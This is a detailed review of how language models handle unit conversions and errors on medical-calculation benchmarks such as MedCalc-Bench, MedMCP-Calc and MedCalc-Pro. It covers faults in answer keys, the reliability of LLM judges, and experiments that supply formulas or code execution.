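A worked example that used the same calculator as the question nearly doubled GPT-4's accuracy on laboratory formulas but added only 6 points on physical measurements such as body mass index. GPT-4 could apparently produce the physical formulas without an example. A worked example can also show which units a formula requires, so some of the gain on laboratory formulas may come from handling units better.

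Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the wrong answers by their earliest error. With the worked example, GPT-4 used a wrong formula or rule in 20% of its answers, extracted a wrong value in 13% and miscalculated in 16%. Without the example, only 8% of answers were counted as miscalculations. The example probably didn't make GPT-4's arithmetic worse, because an answer that starts with the wrong formula isn't counted as a miscalculation even if its arithmetic is also wrong. Units have no category of their own, so a missed conversion could be counted under any of the three.

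### How notes and formulas come to use different units

The notes for 34 of the calculators come from a collection of 180,000 public patient notes, most of them published case reports. Doctors generally write these reports in the units their own laboratories use, but each formula in the benchmark requires a specific unit. The instructions GPT-4 received for extracting the answer key's values therefore allowed several units, such as mg/dL or µmol/L for creatinine and kilograms or pounds for weight. Clinicians wrote the notes for some of the other calculators, and Khandekar and colleagues told them to vary the units.

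A program then converted each value to the unit in the formula and computed the reference answer. It converted laboratory values using the molecular weight of the substance. The answer key is therefore correct only if GPT-4 extracted the right number and unit and the program contains the right conversion. Medical professionals checked the extracted values for the 1,047 test questions, but nobody checked those for the 10,053 training questions.

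The examples that Khandekar and colleagues published include several unit errors. In one, GPT-3.5 recorded a patient's bilirubin as 0.34 centimetres, which was the thickness of the gallbladder wall. It also recorded a systolic blood pressure of 110 mmHg, but 110 was the heart rate, and the note gives no blood pressure. These values were used only to shortlist notes, so the answer key may not contain them.

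The finished material contains two other errors. A reference explanation compares a haemoglobin of 13.0 g/dL with a threshold of "12 mg/dL", which is a thousand times too low. The score is still right because the program compares only the numbers. A sample note has a patient taking 30 mg of the painkiller fentanyl, but the program that wrote such notes stores doses of this form of the drug in micrograms. A model that followed the note would start from a dose a thousand times larger than the one in the answer key.

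### Unit errors in the answer key

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, used language models to help check the programs behind all 55 calculators against their clinical sources. The abstract reports over 20 faults, but the table adds up to 20. Four clearly concern units.

| Calculator | What it estimates | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| HOMA-IR | Insulin resistance | Multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing |
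| Child-Pugh | Severity of liver cirrhosis | Molecular weight of bilirubin entered as 548.66 instead of 584.66 |
| FIB-4 | Liver scarring | Platelet count scaled wrongly |
| Framingham risk score | Risk of heart disease | Values passed to the unit converter in the wrong order |

Multiplying by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it makes the result wrong by the square of that factor. The audit does not specify which quantity the HOMA-IR program converted, but for glucose, whose factor is 18, the error would be 324-fold.

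The bilirubin fault is much smaller, lowering converted values by about 6%. But Child-Pugh adds a point when bilirubin reaches 2 mg/dL, so a small error can change the score. A bilirubin of 36 µmol/L is 2.10 mg/dL with the right molecular weight and 1.98 mg/dL with the wrong one. The patient's score in the answer key would be one point too low, and a model that converted correctly would be marked wrong.

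Platelet counts are easy to scale wrongly because laboratories may report the same count as 150 billion per litre, 150 thousand per microlitre or 150,000 per microlitre. MedCalc-Bench's extraction instructions include a sample platelet count of 1,750,000 per litre, which is roughly 1/100,000 of a normal count.

These faults can't explain much of the models' low scores. The four calculators account for 58 of the original 1,047 questions, or 5.5%, and HOMA-IR for only two. Many of those questions may not need a conversion either.

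Some of the corrections are debatable. One replaces a liver score with its newer version, MELD 3.0, but a newer version does not make the older one wrong. Another concerns CURB-65, a pneumonia score that gives a point for urea above 7 mmol/L, or 19.6 mg/dL. Krohn-Grimberghe changed the program's threshold from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. This seems to introduce an error, because a patient with exactly 20 mg/dL would lose the point despite being above 19.6.

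The audit also found notes whose units conflict with the answer key. GPT-5.2-Thinking retried 198 questions that a weaker model, GLM-4.6V, had failed even with the formula in the prompt, and it still disagreed with the key on 58. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of these disagreements to faults in the key or the marking, including four conflicts over units. In those four cases, a model that read the note's unit correctly could be marked wrong. There may be more such conflicts, because the audit covered only questions that both models failed. However, the audit drew on GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own answers, so it may have favoured the model over the key.

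### Unit errors that still earn a mark

Marking only the final answer can also hide unit errors. One of the 55 calculators estimates serum osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. A common formula is

osmolality = 2 × sodium + glucose ÷ 18 + urea nitrogen ÷ 2.8

with sodium in mmol/L and the other two in mg/dL. Suppose a patient has a sodium of 140 mmol/L, and glucose and urea of 5 mmol/L each. The correct result is 280 + 5 + 5 = 290. A model that enters both fives as mg/dL gets 280 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 282.1, which is only 2.7% too low. The benchmark would accept this answer despite two missed conversions.

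Scoring rules can hide even larger errors. A woman with a haemoglobin of 130 g/L (13 g/dL) gets no points for haemoglobin on a common bleeding score, because her level is above the 12 g/dL threshold. A model that misread it as 130 g/dL would also give her no points.

### New reference answers and corrected releases

A separate audit found faults in a much larger share of the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each test question, with web search and code but without the reference answer. They generally accepted a new answer if at least four copies agreed, which happened for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the reference answer by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases the copies agreed that the note did not allow an answer. Together, these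 cases make up 27% of the benchmark.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions themselves. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. If the originals were right that often among all 286 disputed answers, about 22% of the benchmark would be wrong instead of 27%. The 160 questions on which the copies of Gemini disagreed could contain more errors.

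Ye and colleagues group the faults into wrong extraction, faulty scoring logic and questions that the note can't answer, so they don't count unit faults separately. In one case, GPT-4 apparently extracted a patient's haemoglobin as the albumin level. American laboratories report both in g/dL, so checking the units would not have caught the mistake.

Faulty answers also affect models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and one on the new. On the 50 questions with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9% late in training, compared with 38.4% for the other.

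The developers of MedCalc-Bench began releasing versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and started a replacement, MedCalc-Bench Verified, in December. Ye and colleagues write that the developers had not explained how they verified it. The new release still contains unit errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found the four conflicts among its 1,100 questions.

### Why the published scores do not form a ranking

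The next table combines results from Khandekar and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Krohn-Grimberghe, who also collected scores published elsewhere. All the scores except GPT-4's date from 2025 or early 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well the models in use in December 2026 perform.

| Model | Answer key | Help available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | None | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | Original | Worked example | 50.9% |
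| Claude Opus 4.5 | Probably original | Long reasoning, Python | 61.3% |
| Four leading models, February 2026 | Original, 887 questions | Web search, code | 62.5% to 69.4% |
| The same four models | New answers, 887 questions | Web search, code | 16 to 23 points higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | None | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | Verified, 275 questions | Python | 36.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | Verified | Python | 51.9% |

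The scores in the table don't rank the models, because the test conditions differed. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model released about two years later, but GPT-4 was given a worked example for each calculator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to recall every formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.8% was the best score without such help on MedHELM, Stanford University's leaderboard of medical tests. Without the worked example, GPT-4 scored 37.9%, though on a different answer key.

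Tool use also affects scores. GLM-4.6V outscored its successor, GLM-4.7, by 16 points. Both could run Python, but neither was prompted to, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that only GLM-4.6V did so regularly. If so, the gap reflects the software around the models more than their ability.

The clearest evidence comes from the four models of February 2026, because Ye and colleagues marked the same outputs against both the old and new answer keys. The new key alone raised the scores by 16 to 23 points, to at least 78%. These scores may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, since the 887 questions exclude those on which the copies of Gemini disagreed, which are probably harder. The new answers also came mostly from Gemini, so any mistakes that leading models share would count as correct.

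Other changes can shift scores just as much. Putting the formula in the prompt raised GLM-4.6V's score above 80%. Marking each step instead of only the final answer lowers scores. A fair comparison would need the same questions, answer key, prompt, tools and marking rules for every model.

### Patient databases and several calculators at once

Two benchmarks from 2026 are closer to clinical work because many of their questions do not name the calculator. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 tasks in which a doctor describes a problem, such as a patient with worsening pneumonia, and asks for the appropriate calculations. The model has to choose the calculators, find the patient's data in a hospital-style database and compute the results. It can use web search and Python.

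The table shows the four best of the 23 models tested, and CalcMate-30B, which the researchers trained to use tools. The percentages are averages over the tasks.

| Model | Needed calculators chosen | Needed data found | Calculator results correct | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 53.9% | 27.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.1 |
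| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 0.7 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 33.9% is the average share of results it got right per task, not the share of tasks it completed. Opus chose two thirds of the calculators correctly, so wrong choices explain only some of the failures. CalcMate-30B used Python about twice as often as Opus and found slightly more of the data, but got fewer results right.

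Zhu and colleagues describe in detail one task about a man with severe lung failure. GPT-5 got 2 of the 10 results right. It skipped four calculators, and for others it missed values in the database or wrongly assumed they weren't there. Arithmetic errors were rare for GPT-5 but common in smaller models.

One of the missed results involves an easily overlooked unit problem. The calculator divides the patient's blood oxygen saturation (91%) by the share of oxygen in the air he breathes (80%). The reference answer is 113.8, or 91 ÷ 0.80, so the formula takes the saturation as a whole number and the oxygen share as a fraction. A model that treated both the same way would get 1.14. GPT-5 missed this result only because it did not find the saturation. It handled the 80% correctly in a similar ratio, 68 ÷ 0.80 = 85.

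Zhu and colleagues do not count unit errors separately. Their database follows MIMIC-IV, which comes from an American hospital, so many values are probably already in the units that the calculators expect. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about unit conversion.

In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) do count unit errors. Their benchmark has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. Some cases need one calculator, some need several, and some need a chain in which one calculator's result goes into the next. They also built an agent, a program that guides a language model through choosing the calculators, extracting the values and running the calculations. Before each calculation, the agent checks that the values have the right units.

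| Type of case | Number of cases | Best score with the new agent | Best score with earlier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calculator | 1,048 | 80.2% (gpt-oss-120b) | 76.7% |
| Several calculators | 1,158 | 59.5% (gpt-oss-120b) | 37.6% |
| Chained calculators | 62 | 83.9% (GPT-5 mini) | 61.3% |

Zhao and colleagues present the chained cases as the hardest type, but the best score on them was higher than on the other two types. With only 62 cases, each one changes the score by 1.6 points. The study tested five open models and GPT-5 mini, so the results do not show what the leading commercial models of 2026 could do.

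The error table for gpt-oss-120b lists 75 unit conversion errors in the single-calculator cases (8% of all listed errors), 55 in the cases with several calculators (5%) and none in the chained ones. In the cases with several calculators, most errors came from finding or choosing the calculators, but unit conversions made up 55 of the 237 errors in the values themselves (23%). That share is far higher than the under 2% in the science benchmarks, although the benchmark figures are shares of all types of error. The unit conversion errors remained despite the agent's unit check.

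It is unclear what the table counts. The text describes a manual review of 50 failed cases, but the errors in the table add up to 2,118. The table lists 936 errors for single-calculator cases, although an accuracy of 80.2% means only about 208 wrong answers. It may count every wrong input, including those that did not change the final result.

The reference answers in MedCalc-Pro may also have inherited faults. Zhao and colleagues took the single-calculator cases from a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench and reused the calculation logic from 46 of its calculators. They call this logic validated but do not mention the faults that Krohn-Grimberghe reported earlier in the year.

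## Marking each step to tell arithmetic errors from conceptual ones

A wrong final answer sometimes shows which mistake caused it. For the 70-year-old woman in the worked example, the correct creatinine clearance is 32.7 mL/min, and a benchmark with a 5% tolerance would accept anything from about 31.1 to 34.3. The table shows how several mistakes would change the answer.

| Mistake | Answer (mL/min) | Kind of error | Within 5%? |
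|---|---|---|---|
| Enters 134 without converting it | 0.37 | Conceptual | No |
| Divides by 18, the factor for glucose, instead of 88.4 | 6.7 | Conceptual | No |
| Leaves out the factor of 0.85 for a woman | 38.5 | Conceptual | No |
| Calculates 72 × 1.516 as 106 instead of 109.2 | 33.7 | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Leaves out 0.85 and misreads her weight as 50 kg | 32.1 | Conceptual, twice | Yes |

An answer of 0.37 is 88 times too low, which suggests a missing conversion, but it doesn't show whether the model forgot to convert or misread µmol/L as mg/dL. Likewise, a model would get 38.5 whether it forgot the factor of 0.85 or mistook the patient for a man. In the last row, two errors nearly cancel out, so the answer passes.

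*MedPhysBench* uses this kind of inference systematically. Its author listed 97 mistakes that a medical physicist could make, wrote code to compute the wrong answer each would give, and compared those answers with the models' wrong answers. Eleven of the 97 are unit errors, such as using seconds as hours. All but one of these give an answer outside the tolerance band at least 95% of the time. The exception is reading minutes as decimal hours in the hardest decay problems, which does so only 9% of the time. By contrast, leaving out either of two small corrections in a full beam calibration never moved the answer outside the band.

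Unit errors are therefore among the easiest to detect from a final answer, at least when the affected value largely determines the result. The final answer is less reliable for identifying which mistake the model made. The benchmark's author read the responses and found that the number sometimes matched a mistake the model had not made, and that some of GPT-6 Luna's calibration answers contained two errors that offset each other.

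The width of the band also determines how much arithmetic errors count against a model. Krohn-Grimberghe objects that 5% is hard on models without a calculator, because small errors in logarithms and powers can grow until the answer falls outside the band. Wang and colleagues think 5% is too lenient.

### Four stages marked in turn

Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers, to find the errors that the band hides. The judge, a DeepSeek model, marked each of four stages in the written working right or wrong.

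1. **Formula.** The judge compares the formula with a library covering all 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench.
2. **Extraction.** Every value must match the answer key, and one wrong or missing value fails the stage.
3. **Calculation.** The judge checks only the arithmetic. It doesn't see the reference answer or consider whether the inputs were right.
4. **Final answer.** The result must match the answer key, after a unit conversion if necessary.

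An answer counts as correct only if it passes all four. One question asked for a patient's sodium corrected for high glucose. His sodium was 127 mmol/L and his glucose was 527 mg/dL, so the corrected value is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2 mmol/L. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, using the wrong coefficient and not subtracting 100 from the glucose. This answer is only 1.3% too low, so it passes under the original benchmark, which allows errors of up to 5%. Here 5% is 6.9 mmol/L and the whole correction is only 10.2 mmol/L, so a model could get the correction wrong by two thirds and still pass.

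Wang and colleagues define two measures for each stage. Conditional correctness is the share of answers that pass the stage, among those that passed every earlier stage. The first-error rate is the share of wrong answers whose first error occurs at that stage. The next table shows both measures for an invented set of 100 answers, 50 of which are fully correct.

| Stage | Answers that pass | Conditional correctness | First-error rate |
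|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 80 of 100 | 80% | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Extraction | 60 of 80 | 75% | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Calculation | 54 of 60 | 90% | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Final answer | 50 of 54 | 93% | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Arithmetic is counted as the cause of 12% of these failures, but that figure leaves out any arithmetic errors in the 40 answers that had already failed before the calculation stage. First-error rates therefore understate arithmetic errors when formula errors are common. Khandekar and colleagues' results for PMC-LLaMA-13B, an early medical model, show the same effect. When the model was given a worked example, the share of its answers that failed on the formula fell from 96% to 42%, and the share counted as miscalculated rose from zero to 17%.

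This method has no separate stage for units, so the same answer of 0.37 can fail at different stages. A model that lists the creatinine as 134 mg/dL fails at extraction. A model that lists 134 µmol/L and then puts 134 into the formula has the right formula, the right values and valid arithmetic, so it fails only at the final answer. A model that omits the factor of 0.85 can also fail only at the final answer, because the judge's instructions accept a formula that matches any one of the reference versions, such as the one for men.

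### GPT-4o's drop from 62.7% to 43.6%

GPT-4o scored 62.7% when only the final answer counted and 43.6% when all four stages did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that the earlier marking had hidden. But they also describe a much stricter tolerance, so rounding could explain some of the drop.

The stricter rule requires an answer with two decimal places to be within 0.005 of the correct value, and an answer with one decimal place to be within 0.05. The woman's clearance is 32.71 to two places. A model that rounds her creatinine to 1.52 mg/dL fails with an answer of 32.62, which is 0.3% too low. If it rounded that answer to 33, it would presumably pass, because the tolerance depends on how many decimal places the model writes.

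Rounding is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Of the study's 940 questions, 339 use scoring rules, and their answers already had to match exactly under the old marking. For rounding to explain the whole drop, accuracy on the other 601 would have had to fall by about 30 points. The published instructions to the judge also suggest a smaller effect, because they allow small rounding differences in the calculation and final answers rounded to a whole number. These instructions contradict the stricter rule, which the paper nevertheless applies to the sodium case. Rounding was also the rarest type of error in the paper's breakdown for Llama 3.1 8B.

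Mistakes by the judge could matter more. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps at each stage, 19% of fully correct answers would fail somewhere, and a score of 62.7% would fall to 51% even if every correct answer had sound reasoning. The paper doesn't break down the 19-point drop, so it is unknown how much of it reflects hidden faults in reasoning.

### Eight types of error

Wang and colleagues also had a DeepSeek reasoning model sort the mistakes into eight types. It checked for each type separately, so one answer could have several types of mistake.

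| Type | Example | Arithmetic or conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | Using Cockcroft–Gault for sudden kidney injury | Conceptual |
| Wrong value extracted | Reading a heart rate of 76 as 176 | Conceptual |
| Clinical misinterpretation | Treating a trace of fluid in the abdomen as none | Conceptual |
| Missing value | Calculating without the patient's weight | Conceptual |
| Wrong adjustment for sex, age or similar | Leaving out 0.85 for a woman | Conceptual |
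| Unit conversion | Using 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL | Either |
| Arithmetic | Calculating 3 × 3 as 10 | Arithmetic |
| Rounding | Rounding too early or too much | Arithmetic |

The last column applies the definitions used here and is not part of the original scheme. For unit errors, the instructions describe three forms:

- The model uses a value without converting it to the unit in the formula.
- It attempts a conversion but gets the wrong result, for example with the wrong factor or in the wrong direction.
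- It misunderstands the unit label, for example by confusing mEq/L with mmol/L.

Confusing mEq/L with mmol/L changes a calcium result but not a sodium one. The instructions do not distinguish these cases, so the judge could report a unit error that did not affect the result.

The error types overlap, so one mistake can count twice. A model that writes "creatinine 134 mg/dL" has made both an extraction error and a unit error. Leaving out the 0.85 can count as both a wrong adjustment and a missing coefficient in the formula.

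The scheme doesn't separate faulty calculation from faulty understanding in unit errors. The instructions for arithmetic errors exclude unit conversion, so a misplaced decimal point in 134 ÷ 88.4 counts as a unit error, as does a conversion the model never attempted. The total therefore can't show how many unit errors a calculator would have prevented.

### Where other studies count a missed conversion

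| Study | Where a skipped conversion counts | Errors counted per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Khandekar and colleagues | No fixed place | The earliest |
| Wang and colleagues, four stages | Extraction or final answer | The earliest |
| Wang and colleagues, eight types | Unit conversion, sometimes extraction too | All |
| *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* | Other | Not stated |
| *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* | The program the model wrote | One |
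| Zhao and colleagues | Unit conversion | Unclear |
| *MedPhysBench* | Unit | The one that matches the number |

An error category that mixes unit errors with other problems gives little information about either. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* reports 80 extraction errors and 66 program errors, but the 66 include wrong unit conventions, rounding, date limits and badly formatted answers. *CMedCalc-Bench* (2025), a Chinese benchmark with 69 calculators, also separates extracting the values from computing with them, and a missed conversion falls between those two steps.

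*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* introduces a larger Chinese benchmark, MedCalc-Eval, with 629 equations and 80 scoring scales. The paper uses the same error types as Khandekar and colleagues, with unit conversion errors under "other". It names unit conversion as a remaining difficulty but gives no counts for any error type.

One sample question asks for the average mass of haemoglobin in a red blood cell, given 14.5 g/dL of haemoglobin and 4,730.5 × 10⁹ red cells per litre. The answer is 30.65 picograms. The usual formula takes the cell count in units of 10¹² per litre, so a model that entered 4,730.5 instead of 4.7305 would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The study would count this mistake in the same category as formatting errors, so its results would not distinguish the two.

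A program drew the patients' values at random, and some are impossible. One case has a sodium of 1,793.74 mEq/L, about 13 times the normal level. The model used it to calculate a serum osmolality of 3,607.4 without comment. Such values make unit errors harder to notice, because an implausible number is often the first sign of a wrong unit.

Qwen3-235B-A22B had the best score without special training, at 31.1%. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B on generated problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers, and its score rose from 25.4% to 40.8%. They describe the result as the best on MedCalc-Bench too, but in their table the model's score there fell from 21.5% to 20.0%. They also report fewer knowledge, extraction and calculation errors after training, but they give no counts, so it is unclear whether the model got better at handling units.

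### How far to trust the judges

Wang and colleagues compared their judge with two medical experts and two students, who marked answers to 46 questions from five calculators.

| Stage | Judge and experts agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| Extraction | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Calculation | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Final answer | 97.8% | 95.7% |

The judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, except on extraction. But with only 46 questions, the true agreement on extraction could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Agreement on final answers isn't a fully independent check, because the annotators could see a ready-made verdict on each one and did not have to recheck the answer's precision.

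The judge's agreement with the experts on error types ranged from 73.4% for formula errors to 90.2% for missing values. The students agreed with the experts more often than the judge did on all six types in the table. The table has no figure for unit conversion or for adjustments such as the 0.85, so the reliability of the unit-error counts is unknown. High agreement can also be weak evidence of reliability when an error is rare. If one answer in ten had a missing value, a judge that never reported missing values would still agree with the experts 90% of the time.

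The estimated rate of arithmetic errors can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Wang and colleagues had three models mark answers worked out without code. Among answers whose formula and values the judge accepted, a DeepSeek model found a faulty calculation in 23%, GPT-4o mini in 13% and GPT-4.1 in 4%.

Khandekar and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4's error classifications and found 89% of them correct. That accuracy is good overall, but the misclassifications could still distort the share of a small category such as miscalculations, which made up only 13% of GPT-4's own errors when it answered without a worked example.

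Faults in the answer key add to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues removed 108 questions before their tests, including all those on one heart-rhythm measure, which asked for seconds when the key was in milliseconds. Ye and colleagues point out that Wang's team treated the remaining answers as valid, although the later audit disputed 27% of the original key. Wang's team also discarded 6 of the 52 questions drawn for human marking because their labels were faulty.

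Newer models can be much better at marking. *MedPhysBench* gave twelve models a colleague's worked calculation without a reference solution. Five found at least 98% of the planted errors, nearly always named the first wrong step, and rejected fewer than 2% of the correct calculations. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is newer than the DeepSeek models that were the main judges in the 2025 study, rejected 42% of the correct calculations. The earlier judges had an easier task because they had reference material for most stages.

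A missing step is harder to catch than a wrong one. In another test, *MedPhysBench* left a distance correction out of 20 worksheets but kept every number consistent with the formulas shown. Three strong models caught the omission every time, but three weaker ones each accepted 16 to 18 of the worksheets. One of these, GPT-6 Luna, accepted 16 even though it had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. A skipped unit conversion is also a missing step, but a judge is more likely to notice it if the working shows µmol/L where the formula needs mg/dL.

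### Written steps and how the model reached its answer

Even a perfect judge can mark only the steps a model writes, and the model's answer may not depend on them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, for example, models often reached the right answer despite a false unit conversion inserted into their written steps.

A case in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* shows the same mismatch in a model's own working. The question used CURB-65, a pneumonia score whose urea threshold is rounded to 19 mg/dL in some versions and 20 in others. The model wrote that a patient needs more than 20 mg/dL to get the point, and that this patient's level was known only to be above 19. It gave the point anyway, and the total of 3 was correct. The answer did not follow from the rule the model had stated, and its working does not show why it gave the point.

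Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance correction in 19 of 20 treatment calculations in *MedPhysBench*. Five of those answers stated that the setup doesn't need one, which is a conceptual error. The other 14 never mentioned it, so the model may have held the same false belief or failed to consider the correction. It is similarly unclear why a model puts 134 µmol/L straight into the Cockcroft–Gault formula without comment.

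Commercial models also don't show all of their reasoning. The seven in *MedPhysBench* returned at most a summary of it, and six of them returned a summary for only 63% to 72% of their responses. A judge can see the working in a response, but can't check whether a conversion missing from it appeared in the earlier reasoning.

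## Supplying formulas, code or tools to see which errors disappear

A model's written working often doesn't show why it left out a conversion, but an experiment can narrow down the reasons. Researchers give the model something it may lack, such as the formula or a way to run code, and see which errors disappear. Errors that disappear when the model can run code were probably arithmetic, while those that disappear when it has the formula probably came from missing knowledge. If an error remains in both cases, the model probably misread the notes or misjudged something, such as whether a value needed converting.

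The table applies this to the 70-year-old woman with a creatinine of 134 µmol/L.

| Aid | What it does for the model | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Does the arithmetic, including 134 ÷ 88.4 | Recall the formula, find the values, notice that creatinine needs converting, recall 88.4 |
| Formula in the prompt | Gives the formula and usually the unit it needs | Find the values, notice the mismatch, recall 88.4, calculate |
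| Ready-made calculator | Holds the formula and does the arithmetic | Choose the calculator, enter each value in the right unit |

An error that disappears when a model writes code may not have been arithmetic. Writing a program makes the model spell out each step, which might remind it of a conversion as well as fix its arithmetic. An error that remains when code is available can still be arithmetic, because models don't always use the tools they are given. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, gave models a calculator and a code interpreter for MedCalc-Bench. Some models never used them, and others got the correct result from the tool but submitted a different answer. Gemini 3 Pro and gpt-oss-120b were among the strong models that seemed overconfident in this way.

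### Error counts with formulas and code

Wang and colleagues built MedRaC, a system that combines both aids. It searches a library of formulas from MDCalc, puts the best match in the prompt, and has the model write a Python program for the calculation. They also tested each part alone. The table shows the errors their LLM judge found in answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 940 questions. One answer can contain several errors.

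| Help given | Unit | Arithmetic | Formula | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step reasoning only) | 204 | 426 | 757 | 301 |
| Code execution | 181 | 91 | 776 | 416 |
| Retrieved formula | 107 | 318 | 211 | 213 |
| Retrieved formula and code | 83 | 74 | 170 | 237 |
| One worked example | 82 | 455 | 295 | 194 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 46 | 101 | 818 | 370 |

Code execution removed 79% of the arithmetic errors but only 11% of the unit errors. Retrieved formulas removed 25% of the arithmetic errors and 48% of the unit errors. This suggests that unit errors in this model came more from missing knowledge than from faulty arithmetic.

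Of the 204 unit errors, code alone removed 23, formulas alone removed 97, and the two together removed 121, almost exactly the sum. The two aids therefore seem to fix different errors. Perhaps a tenth of the errors were conversions the model miscalculated, and about half came from missing information about which unit the formula needed. The other 83 remained with both aids.

Wang and colleagues credit code execution with preventing "unit miscalculations" and reducing unit conversion errors, but in their own counts the formulas account for most of the reduction. Code removed 23 errors, which could even be due to chance, since the counts come from single runs with some randomness in the answers.

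The worked example supports the same conclusion, since it could show which units the formula takes but left the arithmetic to the model. Unit errors fell to 82, about as low as with formulas and code together, while arithmetic errors rose slightly to 455. The model still got 729 of the 940 questions wrong, compared with 867 without help, so fewer wrong answers alone don't explain the drop in unit errors.

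However, a low count of unit errors can be a bad sign, because a model that leaves out a value, such as the patient's creatinine, can't get its units wrong. Unit errors were rarest, at 46, when the model reviewed and revised its own answers, but it got only 61 questions right. The judge found missing values in 716 of those answers, up from 308.

These counts are weak evidence about other models. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and without help it got only 8% of the questions right. The reliability of the judge's unit-error labels is unknown, and the error types overlap because a model that remembers the wrong formula may also expect the wrong unit. Wang and colleagues report a similar overall pattern for GPT-4o mini and two Qwen3 models, but they tested those models only with no help and with both aids, so their results can't separate the effect of formulas from that of code.

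### Accuracy with formulas and code

Wang and colleagues also tested MedRaC with each part removed. The full system scored 64.7%, compared with 25.6% without retrieved formulas and 53.1% without code. They don't name the model used, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* attributes the 64.7% to Llama 3.1 8B. But elsewhere in Wang and colleagues' paper, Llama's results average 56.2%, while GPT-4o mini's total 608 of 940, or 64.7%. If the model was GPT-4o mini, its score without either aid can be taken from the same paper and added to the comparison.

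| | No formula supplied | Formula supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| Code | 25.6% | 64.7% |

Using code raised the score by 12 points when the model had the formula and lowered it by 5 points when it didn't. Running code doesn't correct a wrong formula. The prompts also differed in other ways, so code itself may not have caused the 5-point loss.

In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) went further by also giving the models the correct patient values. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on the 1,100 questions in MedCalc-Bench Verified.

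| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient note | 19.6% | 28.7% |
| Note and correct values | 31.4% | 48.4% |
| Note, correct values and formula | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Note, correct values, formula and code execution | 75.3% | 90.5% |

The formula made by far the largest difference. The table somewhat overstates this difference, because the first two prompts included only the first 120 words of the note and the other two included all of it. Code added 7 points for the larger model and 3 for the smaller one, though the 3-point gain could be chance. Code lowered the score of another small model, Mistral 7B, by nearly 8 points. Almost a third of Mistral's programs gave no valid answer, so using code can introduce programming errors in place of arithmetic ones.

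Models still made unit errors with all three aids. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined a sample of the remaining failures and found that some models had invented unit conversions for values supplied in the prompt, while other models had picked the neighbouring band in a scoring table. If a program received the woman's creatinine as 1.516 mg/dL and still divided it by 88.4, her clearance would come out 88 times too high, even though the formula, the value and the arithmetic were all correct.

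Ocampo Osorio and colleagues describe these failures as a matter of "arithmetic hygiene", not clinical knowledge. The term "arithmetic hygiene" is doubtful because the computer did the arithmetic, so an unnecessary conversion is a conceptual error as defined here. They don't report the number of invented conversions. Their questions follow American conventions, and they expect that results in mmol/L would cause more conversion failures.

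Another of their tests suggests that reading the notes is a smaller problem, at least for simple calculators. They wrote Python functions for 22 laboratory, physical and date calculators, so the models only had to find the values in the note. Qwen2.5 7B then got 97.1% of 440 questions right and the 32B model 97.5%. When the models also had to recall the formula and write the program, they scored 39.6% and 57.6% on the same questions. None of the 22 calculators was a scoring rule, which usually requires more interpretation of the notes.

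### The open-book experiment

Krohn-Grimberghe tested newer models with the calculator's specification added to the prompt. The specification contained the formula or scoring rules, a definition of each input and the expected units. GLM-4.6V's accuracy on MedCalc-Bench Verified rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7's accuracy, measured on a quarter of the questions, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. Further instructions on how to read the patient note and work through the calculation changed these scores by less than two percentage points.

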